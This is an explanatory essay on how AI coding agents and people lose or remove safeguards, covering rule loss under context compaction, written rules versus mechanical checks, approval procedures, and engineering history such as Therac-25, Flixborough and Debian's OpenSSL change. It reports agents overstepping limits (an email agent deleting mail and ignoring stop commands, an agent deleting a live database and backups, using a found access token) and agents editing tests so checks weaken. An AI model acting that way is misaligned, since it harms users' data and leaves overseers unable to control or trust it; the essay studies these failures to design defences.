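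The 30% figure probably depends on how tightly Chen compressed the sessions. The violation rate was 7% with summaries of up to 300 words and 28% with 15 words. But long-running agents compact their sessions many times, and in another test the rate rose to 78% after four rounds. DeepSeek also broke the rule in 19 of 20 runs with the standard summarizer from LangMem, a widely used memory toolkit for agents.

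*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) helps explain why developers might not notice when an agent loses a restriction. Its tests on long tasks found that summaries preserve the goal and the agent's progress, and that the agent can reread its files if needed. Some rules that exist only in the context disappear, but the agent can still score well on its task without them.

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, ran into the problem in February 2026. She had asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. The agent "lost my original instruction", she wrote in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, and it began deleting email.

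Re-inserting the instruction might not have prevented the deletions. Yue told the agent to stop several times within a few minutes, and it carried on. Those messages were new, so compaction probably wasn't why it ignored them. If she had given the agent permission to read her mail but not delete it, it couldn't have deleted anything, even if it had forgotten or ignored every instruction.

### Written rules against mechanical checks

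Re-insertion guarantees that the model receives the rule, but not that the model follows it. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2027) found that unenforced written rules greatly reduced misbehavior but did not eliminate it. They distilled 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 detailed rules and gave an agent the relevant ones before each instruction. On 100 new tasks, each containing a step designed to provoke bad behavior, the share of runs in which the agent misbehaved fell from 69.0% to 26.7%.

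*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) uses language models to split a rule file into separate rules and write a check in code for each one. Some checks search the agent's code for forbidden patterns, or for links between parts of the program that should stay apart. Others intercept commands through a small wrapper that runs first when the agent calls a program, and either refuses the command, citing the rule, or passes it on.

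Sharma tried this on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects. With the checks, 88.3% of the agent's final changes broke no rule, compared with 67.0% when the agent had only the text. The figure fell to 50.3% when a second model reviewed each change against the text. The agent fixed 57.3% of the bugs with the checks and 53.0% without them, so the checks did not hinder its work.

The comparison somewhat overstates how well the checks work, because Sharma used the same checks to correct the agent and to score all three versions. Some of the checks were also wrong. People examined a sample of the violations that the checks had flagged in existing code and judged about 83% of them genuine. A model had to interpret the rules before code could enforce them, and Sharma had it interpret unclear rules strictly. "Use pnpm", which names one package manager, became a ban on three others everywhere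 in the project.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets people write the rules in a small language designed for the purpose. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the software asks the user first. For an agent controlling a robot, one rule stops it from pouring liquid onto anything that is not on a list of things that may get wet, so the agent does not have to know that water can damage a laptop.

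With hand-written rules, AgentSpec stopped more than 90% of a coding agent's unsafe programs. A robot agent's hazardous actions fell to 0% in all ten categories tested, while its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, so the results are good evidence that enforcement works once somebody has identified a danger. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from examples missed about 29% of the robot's hazards.

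In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) set out to compare a rule file directly with a mechanical barrier. Four coding agents worked with and without the 278-word file. Three of them were also given tasks where a forbidden action offered a way to finish, such as an administrator's command that would destroy data. A gate between the agents and the service they were using refused any request on a fixed list. The agents tried a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs behind the gate, 3 without the rule file and 2 with it, and the gate blocked all of them.

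A mistake in Dhuri's script spoiled the main comparison. The runs with and without the rule file all took place behind the gate, so nobody knows what the file would have prevented on its own. The file did seem to have some effect. In all five runs without it, one agent used an access token it had found. With the file, that agent tried to use a token once, and the gate stopped it.

The clearest result came from ordinary coding tasks. One line of the file said that any operation that might be retried must require a unique key, so that the same payment could not go through twice. Three agents applied this rule where Dhuri expected. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, applied it to operations that the tasks had not mentioned, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. This reading was defensible because the file also said to choose the strictest interpretation. A written safeguard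 can therefore work differently when a firm changes its agent. A mechanical check applies the same test to every agent, although a mistake in its design would also affect every agent.

### Four places to put a check

A firm can place mechanical safeguards at several points between an agent's decision and the harm. They need different amounts of foresight.

| Safeguard | When it acts | Example | How it can fail |
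|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-commit check | Before a code change is saved to the project | A test that counts charges when the processor's records lag | The agent skips or rewrites the test |
| Tool-call block | Before a command runs | A wrapper that refuses a forbidden command | A different command has the same effect |
| Permission limit | When another system receives the request | A token that can manage web domains but not delete storage | Someone issues a token that allows too much |
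| Deletion protection | After a deletion request | A 48-hour delay before data disappears | One way of deleting data bypasses the delay |

A pre-commit check can examine a whole change and catch subtle mistakes, but it checks only code. It could not have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted the database with a direct command. A tool-call block would have helped if somebody had anticipated that command. A permission limit requires less foresight, because it doesn't matter which command the agent uses or why. Deletion protection requires the least, because whoever sets it up only has to assume that somebody will eventually delete the wrong thing. It also gives people time to notice the mistake.

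Adding layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. Two safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in ten will together miss one in a hundred only if their failures are unrelated. The command that deleted PocketOS's live data also deleted its backups, so the backups were not an independent second layer.

The later layers could not have caught the deletion of the five-second wait, because the agent was allowed to edit that file, ran no dangerous command, and deleted no data. Only a test of the payment service's behavior could have caught it. Much of the erosion described so far happens through permitted edits like this one, so the second view depends heavily on such tests, which take more foresight to write than the other checks.

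### What a check cannot foresee

The payment service's existing tests missed the double charges because nobody had thought to simulate a slow processor. Omissions like this are a common cause of software failure. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, a study of a radiation therapy machine that overdosed patients, Leveson and Turner (1993) point out that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as omissions and mishandled conditions, rather than coding errors. Checks based on the same requirements will have the same gaps.

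Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, also proves a limit that no amount of foresight can remove. In the paper, a gatekeeper reads each program an agent submits and decides in advance whether it may run. A program is safe if it never performs one forbidden action, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. The proof shows that no rulebook can approve every safe program and no unsafe one while providing evidence for each approval that a machine can check in finite time.

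The proof uses a program that runs some computation and, if it finishes, opens the safe. This program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. If the rulebook could supply evidence for every safe program, anyone could find out whether a computation ever finishes by running it while searching for evidence that the corresponding program is safe. Either the computation would finish or the search would find the evidence. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can settle this question for every computation, so the rulebook can't exist.

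Anyone who runs an unsafe program for long enough will see it open the safe, so for a ban like this, checkable evidence can cover all the violations but not all the programs that comply. For a rule that a program must eventually answer every request, Pérez-Acle shows that checkable evidence can't fully cover either group.

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The agent can submit programs that express any computation, with no fixed limit on how long they run.
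- The rule concerns what a program visibly does, and not what its text looks like.
- Every verdict must come with evidence that a machine can check.

Relaxing any of them opens a way out. With a time limit, the gatekeeper can simply run the program in isolation until the limit, although a checker that is always right can't in general be much faster than that. A firm can also stop judging programs in advance and block the forbidden action at the moment a program attempts it, as tool-call blocks and permission limits do. Or it can accept that it will refuse some safe programs. If P is the set of all permitted programs and O the set that the firm actually needs to run, the gatekeeper needs only a checkable set A that satisfies

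O ⊆ A ⊆ P

For instance, A might contain only programs in a simple standard form that never mention the forbidden action.

The problem is also rare in ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million programs at random, and about 1.6% were unsafe. Watching each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one whose behavior could be established. The hard cases are programs built to defeat the gatekeeper, so the theorem is more relevant to deliberate bypass than to an agent that deletes a check because it looks redundant.

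Forgotten safeguards pose a more serious difficulty, because Pérez-Acle assumes that somebody has stated the rule exactly before the theorem is applied. In the migration that Alves and colleagues studied, nobody had declared the protection for default consumption codes as a rule, so there was nothing to build a check from. A check can preserve a safeguard after people forget its purpose, but somebody must first understand that purpose well enough to write the check.

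Pérez-Acle offers useful advice for writing a safeguard's requirements. Evidence can confirm that a program did something but not that it will never do something, so a requirement like "record an approval before the first payment" is easier to check than "never make an improper payment".

### When the agent can edit the check

An agent can also change the tests in a project's own files. Dhuri examined 504 steps of ordinary coding work and found 45 in which an agent had changed existing tests in a suspicious way. The agents removed 101 lines that stated what a result should be. Some of these edits may have been legitimate, since the tasks changed what the programs were supposed to do. The agents' code never passed the edited tests while failing the original ones. Still, a line that protects against a rare harm could disappear unnoticed among a hundred such edits.

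A firm can't lock every test, because tests have to change when the software does. Dai and Wang's guidance tells agents not to weaken a failing check unless changing it is part of the task, but this is another written rule that the agent may not follow. A more reliable solution is to keep the few checks that protect against serious harm where the agent can't edit them, and to have a person approve any change to them, which the third view covers.

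The protection has to cover everything the check is made from. Sharma's checks run without permission to change files, but software generates them from the rule file, so anyone who can edit that file can change what the checks enforce. Sharma suggests that agents could propose corrections to badly worded rules they run into, and advises firms to guard rule files as strictly as the files that control their automated builds.

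Locking a check also leaves the original problem in place, because people can forget why the check exists, too. Suppose the payment test keeps the safeguard working for ten years, then blocks an agent's change, and the agent asks for permission to remove the test. The person who gets the request will see a test that requires a strange delay, and may know no more about it than the agent does.

The first view suggests an easy remedy. Sharma's checks print the rule that the agent has broken and often suggest what to do instead. They could also print the reason: "This test fails if a customer could be charged twice when the processor's records lag." People rarely look up a check's history, but anyone who wants to remove a check has probably just read its error message.

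### The interlocks missing from the Therac-25

People can also come to believe that they don't need a safeguard because it works silently. Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, devices that physically prevent a machine from operating in a dangerous state. The manufacturer, AECL, left out some of the interlocks in the Therac-25 and relied on its computer for much of this protection.

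The Therac-20 contained the same software error that investigators linked to the deaths in Tyler, Texas. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the Therac-20's interlocks had limited the consequences. They protected patients from a fault that nobody knew about, as the second view says a safeguard should. But with no accident to prompt an investigation, the fault stayed in the software, and nobody could tell from the Therac-20's safe record how much the interlocks had contributed to it.

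The firm had entirely forgotten the purpose of the five-second wait. AECL's engineers, by contrast, presumably knew what an interlock was for, but they didn't know that these interlocks were compensating for a real error. Even a good record of why the interlocks were installed would not have included that, because the people who installed them could not have known it either. Levitt and March's "superstitious learning" fits the case well, since it would have been natural to credit the software for safety that the hardware had provided.

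Leveson's 30-year retrospective, *The Therac-25*, finds that many engineers still have great confidence in software, and that where machines do have hardware backups, software often controls them. Such a backup may fail together with what it is supposed to back up. Tests have a similar weakness when an agent maintains them alongside the code, because one mistaken belief can lead the agent to change both.

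Silent safeguards can at least leave a record. Dhuri's gate logged each request it refused and the rule that applied, so anyone who proposed to remove the gate could look up the 11 requests it had stopped. If the Therac-20 had recorded every time an interlock prevented an overdose, and somebody had read the records, AECL might have found the error before it built the next machine. A log helps less when the danger is rare, because it may stay empty for years whether the danger has gone or just hasn't come up. To tell the difference, someone has to recreate the danger on purpose (see the fifth view).

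## Third view: require proof and approval before removal

A mechanical check can stop an agent from deleting a safeguard, but someone still has to decide how to answer when the agent asks for permission. On the third view, a safeguard stays until whoever wants to remove it shows what it was for and why removing it is safe, and a person responsible for it agrees. This reverses the usual burden of proof in firms, where people who want to keep a safeguard have to justify its cost.

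### Chesterton's fence and Kletz's rule

The best-known statement of this view is in *The Thing*, a 1929 book by the English writer G. K. Chesterton. In an essay defending the family household, Chesterton imagines a fence or gate across a road. One reformer sees no use for it and wants to remove it. A more intelligent reformer refuses for that reason and tells him to "go away and think". If the first reformer can come back and explain the fence's use, the second may let him destroy it. Chesterton argues that somebody must have had a reason for building the fence, and nobody can judge that reason without knowing it.

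Chesterton's rule only forbids removing an institution out of ignorance, and he does not say that old fences are good. Someone who knows how an institution arose may be able to say that its purposes were bad, that they have become bad, or that it no longer serves them.

The argument assumes that people rarely build things for no reason. That assumption is safer for a fence, which takes work to put up, than for a line of code that an agent wrote in a second because similar code nearby had the same line. Even a builder who had a reason could have been wrong, as in Levitt and March's superstitious learning. Chesterton also doesn't say what to do when nobody can recover the reason for a fence, and a firm that applied his rule literally would have to keep that fence forever.

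In *Lessons from Disaster*, Kletz gave engineers a version of the rule: "Never remove equipment before you know why it was installed." The same applies to abandoning a procedure. Kletz offered the rule as one of several ways to stop accidents from recurring in the same company. Another was to note the reason in every instruction, code and standard, which is the first view. Doing so would make the rule much easier to follow.

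### From Flixborough to a written procedure

Chemical companies began to turn this idea into a procedure after a disaster at Flixborough in England. In March 1974, workers at the Nypro factory there installed a temporary pipe to bypass part of the plant. On June 1 the pipe failed and released about 50 tons of hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, and the explosion killed 28 people. Few engineers have the specialized knowledge to design such a pipe. Kletz (1976) points out in *Must Plant Modifications Lead to Accidents?* that the men who built it lacked this knowledge and did not realize they needed it.

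Flixborough was a bad addition to a plant, not the removal of a safeguard. But Kletz's text, a newsletter for staff of the chemical company ICI, also describes an almost pure case of a forgotten reason. Designers had connected ICI's air lines for breathing masks to the top of the main compressed-air pipe, and the system worked for thirty years without complaint. Then a man wearing a mask inside a vessel got a faceful of water, and a colleague had to rescue him. Workers had replaced the main pipe and moved the connection to the bottom, where any water in the pipe would run into it. Nobody remembered why the connection had been at the top or realized that its position mattered.

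From February 1975 a group of ICI managers and engineers met nearly every week to discuss such incidents. Their division then required written authorization from a competent manager and engineer before anyone modified a plant or process, however cheap or temporary the change. The two had to check, among other things, whether the change affected relief valves, which release excess pressure, or automatic shutdowns and alarms. A form helped them look for consequences, and Kletz advised people filling it in to assume that every new valve would cut equipment off from its protective device until they had shown otherwise.

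These checks need not take long. In 1972, two years before Flixborough, a company found a hole in a large vessel and replaced the vessel with a temporary pipe. Specialists designed the pipe and its supports, and staff examined the rest of the equipment for similar damage. The plant was running again in nine days, which Kletz says was only several days longer than the work at Flixborough took.

### What the American rule requires

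The United States made management of change a legal duty through OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), a regulation from the federal workplace safety agency. Its paragraph on the subject, 29 CFR 1910.119(l), appears in DOE's *Management of Change* (2004), part of an Energy Department handbook. Employers must have written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect a hazardous process. Before any change, they must consider:

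1. the technical basis for the change;
2. its effect on safety and health;
3. any modifications to operating procedures;
4. the time period the change needs;
5. who must authorize it.

Companies must also inform and train the employees a change affects. If the change is significant enough to alter the plant's written safety information, a further review before start-up must confirm that the company followed these steps.

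The list requires the technical basis of the proposed change, but does not directly require the reason the existing equipment is there. Someone who investigates the second item thoroughly will have to find that reason, but someone filling in a form quickly may not. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* helps elsewhere by requiring companies to keep written information on the design basis of relief systems. If the original technical information no longer exists, a case that Chesterton left open, a company may develop it again as part of a hazard analysis.

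The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. Without the exemption, a plant would need a hazard review to change a gasket. But the exemption depends on the specification being complete. If ICI's specification for the compressed-air main did not mention where the breathing-air connection belonged, an engineer could have regarded the new pipe as an equivalent replacement and skipped the review. A company that has forgotten why a feature matters may therefore not notice when a replacement changes it.

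People can also remove a safeguard during routine work without proposing a change. In 2021, three contract workers at a plant in La Porte, Texas, were removing a valve's actuator, the device that turns it, so that they could use the valve to isolate a pipe for repair. According to AIChE's *Knowing “Why” Makes Tasks Safer* (2025), a safety bulletin for chemical engineers, they also removed parts that held back the pressure. About 164,000 pounds of a corrosive and toxic mixture erupted, and two of the workers died. Requiring approval for changes would do little here, because the workers did not know they were changing a safeguard. AIChE advises trainers to explain why people perform a critical task in a particular way.

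### Reorganizations as changes to the plant

A job can be a safeguard too. Kletz wrote a short play in which a board of directors appoints a team of specialists after an explosion, insisting that it must never happen again. Ten years later, the last specialist retires under a different board. One director thinks he had some kind of inspection job but isn't sure what. The board doesn't replace him, and the play ends with another explosion.

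Kletz (2003), in *The Management of Organisational Change*, proposes treating decisions such as abolishing a job like changes to equipment. A company usually asks the jobholder for a list of duties, but the list tends to miss things the person does by custom, such as looking after a machine that no other fitter understands. Flixborough had a similar gap because the site's only mechanical engineer had left before a successor arrived. A senior engineer from one of the owning companies was available for advice, but the men designing the pipe saw no need to ask.

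Kletz would have a group consider questions such as whether enough experienced people will remain to handle an emergency, using past incidents as tests. Anyone who answered "not a problem" would have to give reasons.

American regulators have only partly adopted this approach. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Two years later the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates such accidents, recommended that OSHA require reviews of reorganizations, staffing changes and policy changes such as budget cuts. *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), a memo from OSHA's head of enforcement, explained how the existing rule applied to organizational changes but did not add to the types of change the rule covered. The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013) still rated OSHA's response as unacceptable.

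Some local rules are stricter. Contra Costa Health's *Management of Organizational Changes* (2024), guidance from a California county, requires a review before permanent staffing changes in operations, maintenance, safety or emergency response. It treats any change lasting more than 90 days as permanent, so a company can't avoid the review by calling a long vacancy temporary.

### How well approval has worked in industry

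Kletz's newsletter roughly compares two kinds of modification at ICI. Some needed a manager or committee to approve the money, while others were so cheap that a foreman's note was enough. The financial procedure existed mainly to control costs, but it gave technical staff a reason to look at each proposal carefully. Kletz had more trouble finding serious incidents caused by modifications that had gone through it. This suggests that review helps, though Kletz doesn't say how many modifications of each kind there were, and the cheap ones may have been far more common.

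Even careful people missed hazards. One design team worried that cold gas from a vent stack might sink to the ground and catch fire, so it agreed to blow steam up the stack. The team made this decision more than a year before start-up, so it was not rushed. The steam condensed, the water froze and blocked the stack, and the tank ruptured.

At another plant, the start-up team knew that modifications could have unexpected consequences and looked for them each time. A review a year later found twelve places where the original assumptions about pressure relief no longer held and the plant needed a new, larger or repositioned relief valve. Kletz warns that the answers on the form can be no better than the knowledge of the people completing it.

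Companies also do not always follow their procedures or keep accurate records. In 1999 an accident involving temporary valves burned an inspector at the Citgo refinery in Lemont, Illinois. Citgo had installed the valves during a fire in 1983, and its records listed them as removed, according to Chemical Processing. ISHN's *Managing process changes* lists changes to equipment design and operating procedures among the areas where OSHA commonly finds violations. Kletz cites a 2002 survey in which nearly half of the American companies that replied said their procedures covered organizational change.

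These cases suggest that a required review makes people look for the purpose of what they are changing, and that they sometimes find it. The cases do not show how many accidents the reviews have prevented, because investigators write reports only when something goes wrong.

### Six steps for an agent

A firm could give its agents a similar procedure. The table applies one to the five-second wait in the invented payment service.

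| Step | For the five-second wait | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that the change touches a safeguard | Treat an unexplained delay before a payment check as protective | The change disables a safeguard somewhere else |
| Search the history for its origin | Find the entry "adjust retry timing", then read tickets and refunds from the same weeks | Nobody recorded the problem |
| State what it prevents | "A second charge when a reply is lost and the processor's records lag" | A plausible guess passes for an explanation |
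| Test that hazard | Drop a reply from a simulated processor whose records lag | The simulation repeats the agent's mistake |
| Get approval from a named owner | Send the explanation and test results to the person responsible for payments | The owner approves out of habit |
| Keep the change reversible | Put the wait behind a switch and remove it for a few payments first | Switching back does not undo the harm |

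Detection is difficult because a change can defeat a safeguard without altering it. In one of the twelve cases from Kletz's plant, a single relief valve protected two vessels joined by an open pipe. Someone fitted a valve in that pipe, and closing it would cut one vessel off from the relief valve. Similarly, in Alves and colleagues' migration, the agent rebuilt the duplicate check correctly, but nothing ran it. A tool that only looks for edits to labeled safeguards would miss both problems.

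Agents have an advantage over engineers in searching the history, since engineers may skip the search for lack of time. If the history doesn't contain the reason for the wait, the agent can try to work it out again, as OSHA's rule allows, by asking what could go wrong without the wait. A test that finds no harm then shows only that the harm the agent thought of does not occur. The owner still has to decide whether the gain is worth the remaining risk, and the answer should probably be different for a formatting check than for a limit on payments.

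An agent can also state a purpose without understanding it well enough to judge the change. An operator at Esso's Longford plant, asked in a test on procedures why a certain valve had to close at low temperatures, answered "thermal damage", and the examiner marked this correct. Kletz reports that at the inquiry into the 1998 explosion, the same operator had no idea what the phrase meant. A language model can easily produce a similarly acceptable answer. The fourth step guards against this, because an explanation like "a second charge when the processor's records lag" is specific enough to simulate, while "improves reliability" is not.

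A gradual rollout adds little protection against rare harms. If removing the wait everywhere would cause three double charges a week, removing it for 1% of payments would cause about one every 33 weeks. The agent could watch the trial for a month, see no double charges and wrongly conclude that the wait was useless.

### Debian asked first

The hardest case for this view is a change that the volunteers who produce the Debian version of Linux made to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In April 2006, someone reported that Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, gave warnings about programs that used OpenSSL. Debian's OpenSSL maintainer traced the warnings to two identical lines in the random number generator, which supplies the unpredictable data OpenSSL uses to make secret keys.

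Each line mixed the contents of a block of memory into the generator's pool. Removing one of them would have done little harm, because its block could contain leftover data that nobody depended on. The other line's block contained the unpredictable data that made the keys secret.

On May 1 the maintainer posted both lines to OpenSSL's development mailing list and proposed removing them. The maintainer admitted not knowing what effect this would have on the generator, except that the pool might receive less randomness. A member of the OpenSSL team replied in favor of removal if it helped with debugging. The maintainer removed both lines, and the altered version entered Debian in September 2006.

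From then on, almost the only thing that varied when the software made a key was the process ID, a number that Linux gives each running program. Linux allowed at most 32,768 process IDs by default. An attacker could therefore make every possible key in advance for a given key type, key length and kind of computer. Debian announced the flaw on May 13, 2008, about 20 months after the change.

The Debian maintainer consulted the people who should have known, and one of them agreed to the removal, but the keys were still left unsafe. Chesterton and Kletz also require the person proposing a removal to know what the thing is for, and the maintainer had said plainly that the effect was unclear. Under a strict version of the rule, the removal would have had to wait until somebody found out. The person who replied may also have been thinking of a developer's test copy rather than software for everyone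 who used Debian.

OpenSSL's developers had put a comment beside the nearly harmless line saying that Purify, another memory checker, flagged it, and had added a switch for leaving the line out. The vital line had no such comment or switch. As with the unprotected variables on Ariane 5, a reader could see that the programmers had treated similar cases differently but not why.

A test of the hazard might have exposed the mistake if it had checked whether different computers ever made the same key. The generator would probably have passed ordinary statistical tests on one long stream of numbers, because its output still looked random. With 32,768 equally likely process IDs, about 213 keys of the same kind give an even chance that two of them match. But Linux assigns process IDs in order, so a test on a single machine would have found no repeats until the IDs started again from the beginning.

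Being able to reverse the change did not help much either. Debian could restore the line quickly, but users had to find and replace the weak keys they had made since 2006.

### When changes outnumber reviewers

Debian's maintainer sent one question to one mailing list, but an owner responsible for many agents' work might get hundreds of requests a week. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) uses a simple model to show what happens when people can no longer read every change.

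Suppose agents make r changes a week, and each change relies on k pieces of project knowledge, such as a decision or a record of what is running. Each piece has a probability s of being stale, meaning that its source has changed since anyone last verified it. If the pieces go stale independently, all k are current with probability (1 − s)^k, so on average r[1 − (1 − s)^k] changes a week rely on at least one stale piece.

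Reviewers can read c changes a week. The share they read, ρ (rho), is 1 if r is no larger than c, and c/r otherwise. When they read a change that rests on stale knowledge, they catch it with probability d. They therefore catch a share ρd of such changes, and the number that escape each week is

E = r[1 − (1 − s)^k](1 − ρd)

Gholinejad illustrates this with k = 5, s = 0.05 and d = 0.8, so about 22.6% of changes rest on stale knowledge. Suppose reviewers can read 100 changes a week. If agents make 50, reviewers read them all, and about 2.3 changes built on stale knowledge escape (50 × 0.226 × 0.2). If agents make 500, reviewers read a fifth of them and catch only 16% of the changes built on stale knowledge. About 95 then escape (500 × 0.226 × 0.84), 42 times as many as when agents make 50.

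Below the limit, each additional change adds 0.045 escapes. Above it, each adds 0.226, the same as with no review. More capable agents don't improve this if their main effect is to raise r. The table shows the effect of two remedies, keeping records fresher and having code check every change.

| Changes per week | Share of knowledge that is stale | Checking | Escapes per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | People read all of them | 2.3 |
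| 500 | 5% | People read 100 | 95 |
| 500 | 1% | People read 100 | 21 |
| 500 | 5% | Code checks all, catching 90% | 11 |
| 500 | 1% | Code checks all, catching 90% | 2.5 |

These are illustrations, not measurements. E counts exposure to error rather than actual errors, because a change that rests on a stale record may still be right. The model also keeps s fixed as r rises, although agents' own changes make other records stale, and Gholinejad acknowledges that this would make matters worse. The model covers only knowledge that was written down and later went out of date, whereas the five-second wait had no record at all. To model lost reasons, one would replace the bracketed expression with the share of changes that remove something needed, and limited review would have the same effect.

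Gholinejad also looked for signs of stale knowledge in 452 of the most popular public projects on GitHub in October 2026. Of these, 220 (48.67%) had a rule file for agents in one of the standard places. Among the files that named paths within the project, the median share of paths that did not exist was between 9.5% and 22%, depending on what counted as a path. Some of the missing paths may name files that the software creates when it runs, so this share isn't an estimate of s. Rule files left unchanged through more of their project's commits did not have more missing paths, which counts against the idea that records get steadily worse with neglect.

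### Approval as a habit

Approval can become habitual, which lowers d, but the model assumes that reviewers are as alert at their hundredth change as at their first. At 50 changes a week, if d fell from 0.8 to 0.4, escapes would triple from 2.3 to 6.8, even though somebody had approved every change.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent, Claude Code. This fits the idea that people stop reading and click yes, but it doesn't prove it, because most prompts concern ordinary commands and perhaps 93% of them deserved approval. Measuring the habit would require knowing how often people refuse requests they should refuse. The figure does show how little practice users get at refusing. Someone who approves thirteen of every fourteen requests has good reason to expect the next one to be fine, and a request to remove a forgotten safeguard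 looks much like the others.

Gholinejad suggests recording what reviewers have refused, because a review step where nothing is ever refused is only a formality. A firm could then check whether an owner's last hundred decisions included any refusals.

### Reviewing fewer things

One reply to the volume objection is to ask for approval only when a change touches a safeguard. Suppose 50 of the 500 weekly changes do. Reviewers who can read 100 changes a week have time for all of them. If a detector flags 90% of these changes and reviewers catch 80% of the bad ones they read, reviewers will catch 72% of bad changes to safeguards, compared with 16% if they read a random fifth of all changes. They would also have time for 55 false alarms. Fewer prompts might keep them more attentive too. All this depends on detection, which is the weakest of the six steps.

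Kletz's answer was to make fewer changes. The form came with a prior question about whether the modification was necessary at all, and in ICI's experience the procedure led to fewer modifications as well as better ones. Gholinejad grants that a project could likewise limit its agents to the number of changes people can read, but notes that this gives up much of what the agents can do. The limit may be too strict for routine features, but few firms need to remove 500 safeguards a week, so it seems reasonable for changes to safeguards.

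Firms could also have agents review other agents' changes, which raises c cheaply. Gholinejad objects that an agent that reads only the change, like a human reviewer, cannot tell whether the knowledge it relies on is still current.

Gholinejad proposes that people review decisions while code checks each change against them. Decisions are fewer than changes and easier to read. In an invented example, a project decides not to store copies of a price on users' devices and records the reason. Months later, an agent asked to speed up the software adds such copies. The change is fast and passes its tests, but a check against the decision records finds the contradiction. The agent must then withdraw the change, or a person must approve a new decision that explains why the old reason no longer applies. This automates the search for reasons that Chesterton's rule requires, and people only have to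 consider the few changes that conflict with a recorded decision.

This check, like other mechanical checks, cannot protect a safeguard whose purpose nobody has stated. It works best for new safeguards, and for old ones only after somebody has found out why they were added.

The requirement may also be hard to sustain. Gholinejad built the proposal into a plugin for Claude Code but reports no measured benefit. During the plugin's development, its repositories contained no decision records, and its log of lessons stopped 33 days before the last commit. Kletz warned in 1976 that every system for authorizing changes lapses after a while unless somebody checks that people still use it.

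## Fourth view: keep people who understand the system

Someone whose approval is needed to remove a safeguard has to know enough about the system to tell when to refuse. On the fourth view, records and tests cannot supply most of that knowledge, because maintainers know much about a system that they could not write down. In that case, only people who work with the system know why a safeguard exists, so a firm has to keep some of them and keep them working on it.

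In the payment example, the engineer who added the five-second wait would have objected to deleting it, without needing a comment that explained it. A colleague who had spent a few months handling refunds with that engineer might have objected too.

### Naur's argument

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made the classic case for this view. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, treats a program's text and documents as secondary products. The main product is a "theory" that the programmers hold. Naur takes the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom people have a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. The argument has five premises:

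1. A program in use must keep changing, because the world around it changes.
2. To change it well, a programmer must know what each part deals with in the world, why it is the way it is, and how a new demand resembles something the program already does.
3. Nobody can write all of this down.
4. Newcomers can acquire it only by working closely with people who have it.
5. When the team that has it dissolves, the program dies.

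The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Naur compares seeing that a new demand resembles an old one to recognizing a face or a tune, which people do without a list of criteria. Similarly, a programmer can cite a design rule in a written justification, but must judge whether the rule is relevant, and applying a second rule to decide that would also take judgment.

A dead program can keep running and producing useful results. Its death becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur calls it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documents alone, and advises a new team to discard the old text and solve the problem afresh. This advice is risky for safeguards, because the new team may have to learn about each hazard from the harm it causes.

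Naur gives two cases as evidence. In the first, a group had written a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A second group set out to extend it and received the annotated program, long design discussions and personal advice. In several major cases, the second group proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure, even though the documentation discussed the facilities they should have used at length. The original programmers saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over without this guidance. About ten years later, the structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

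The second case was a system of about 200,000 lines of code for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it for years. They relied on what they knew and the annotated program, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had full documentation but regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

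These cases show that good documents were not enough for those readers, but they leave open whether other documents could have been. The second compiler group had the relevant passages and failed to use them. The problem may have been finding and applying the information rather than expressing it. Neither case involves a safeguard, but Naur's argument is relevant to the weakest step in the approval procedure, which is detecting that a change affects a safeguard at all. Someone who understands the whole system can notice that a change threatens a safeguard even if the safeguard isn't mentioned in the change.

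### Surgery by people who don't know the design

In *Software Aging*, the software engineer David Parnas (1994) calls this kind of damage "ignorant surgery". The designer of a program usually had a simple concept in mind. People who don't know the concept make changes that violate it, and anyone reading the program then has to know both the original rules and the exceptions. The people making the changes never understood the program, and after many such changes the original designers no longer understand it either.

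An organization can lose its understanding of a system even if nobody leaves. Suppose a firm's software sends every payment through one function that enforces a spending limit. A maintainer who doesn't know this adds a separate route for refunds that bypasses the function. The function still works and its tests still pass, but an engineer who confidently tells colleagues that every payment is checked is now wrong.

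Parnas draws a different lesson from this than Naur does. He wants precise documentation, and reviews by people responsible for the product's long-term future. He also reports a case that counts against Naur. He asked an undergraduate to document a broken program whose author had left the country. To write the documentation, the student had to examine every routine. The student suggested some changes, and the program worked again.

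This is a single anecdote, but it casts doubt on "strictly impossible". Naur could reply that the student built a new theory, which might differ from the author's. That reply matters more for safeguards than for most code, because a newcomer can get a program running while believing that one of its checks has no purpose.

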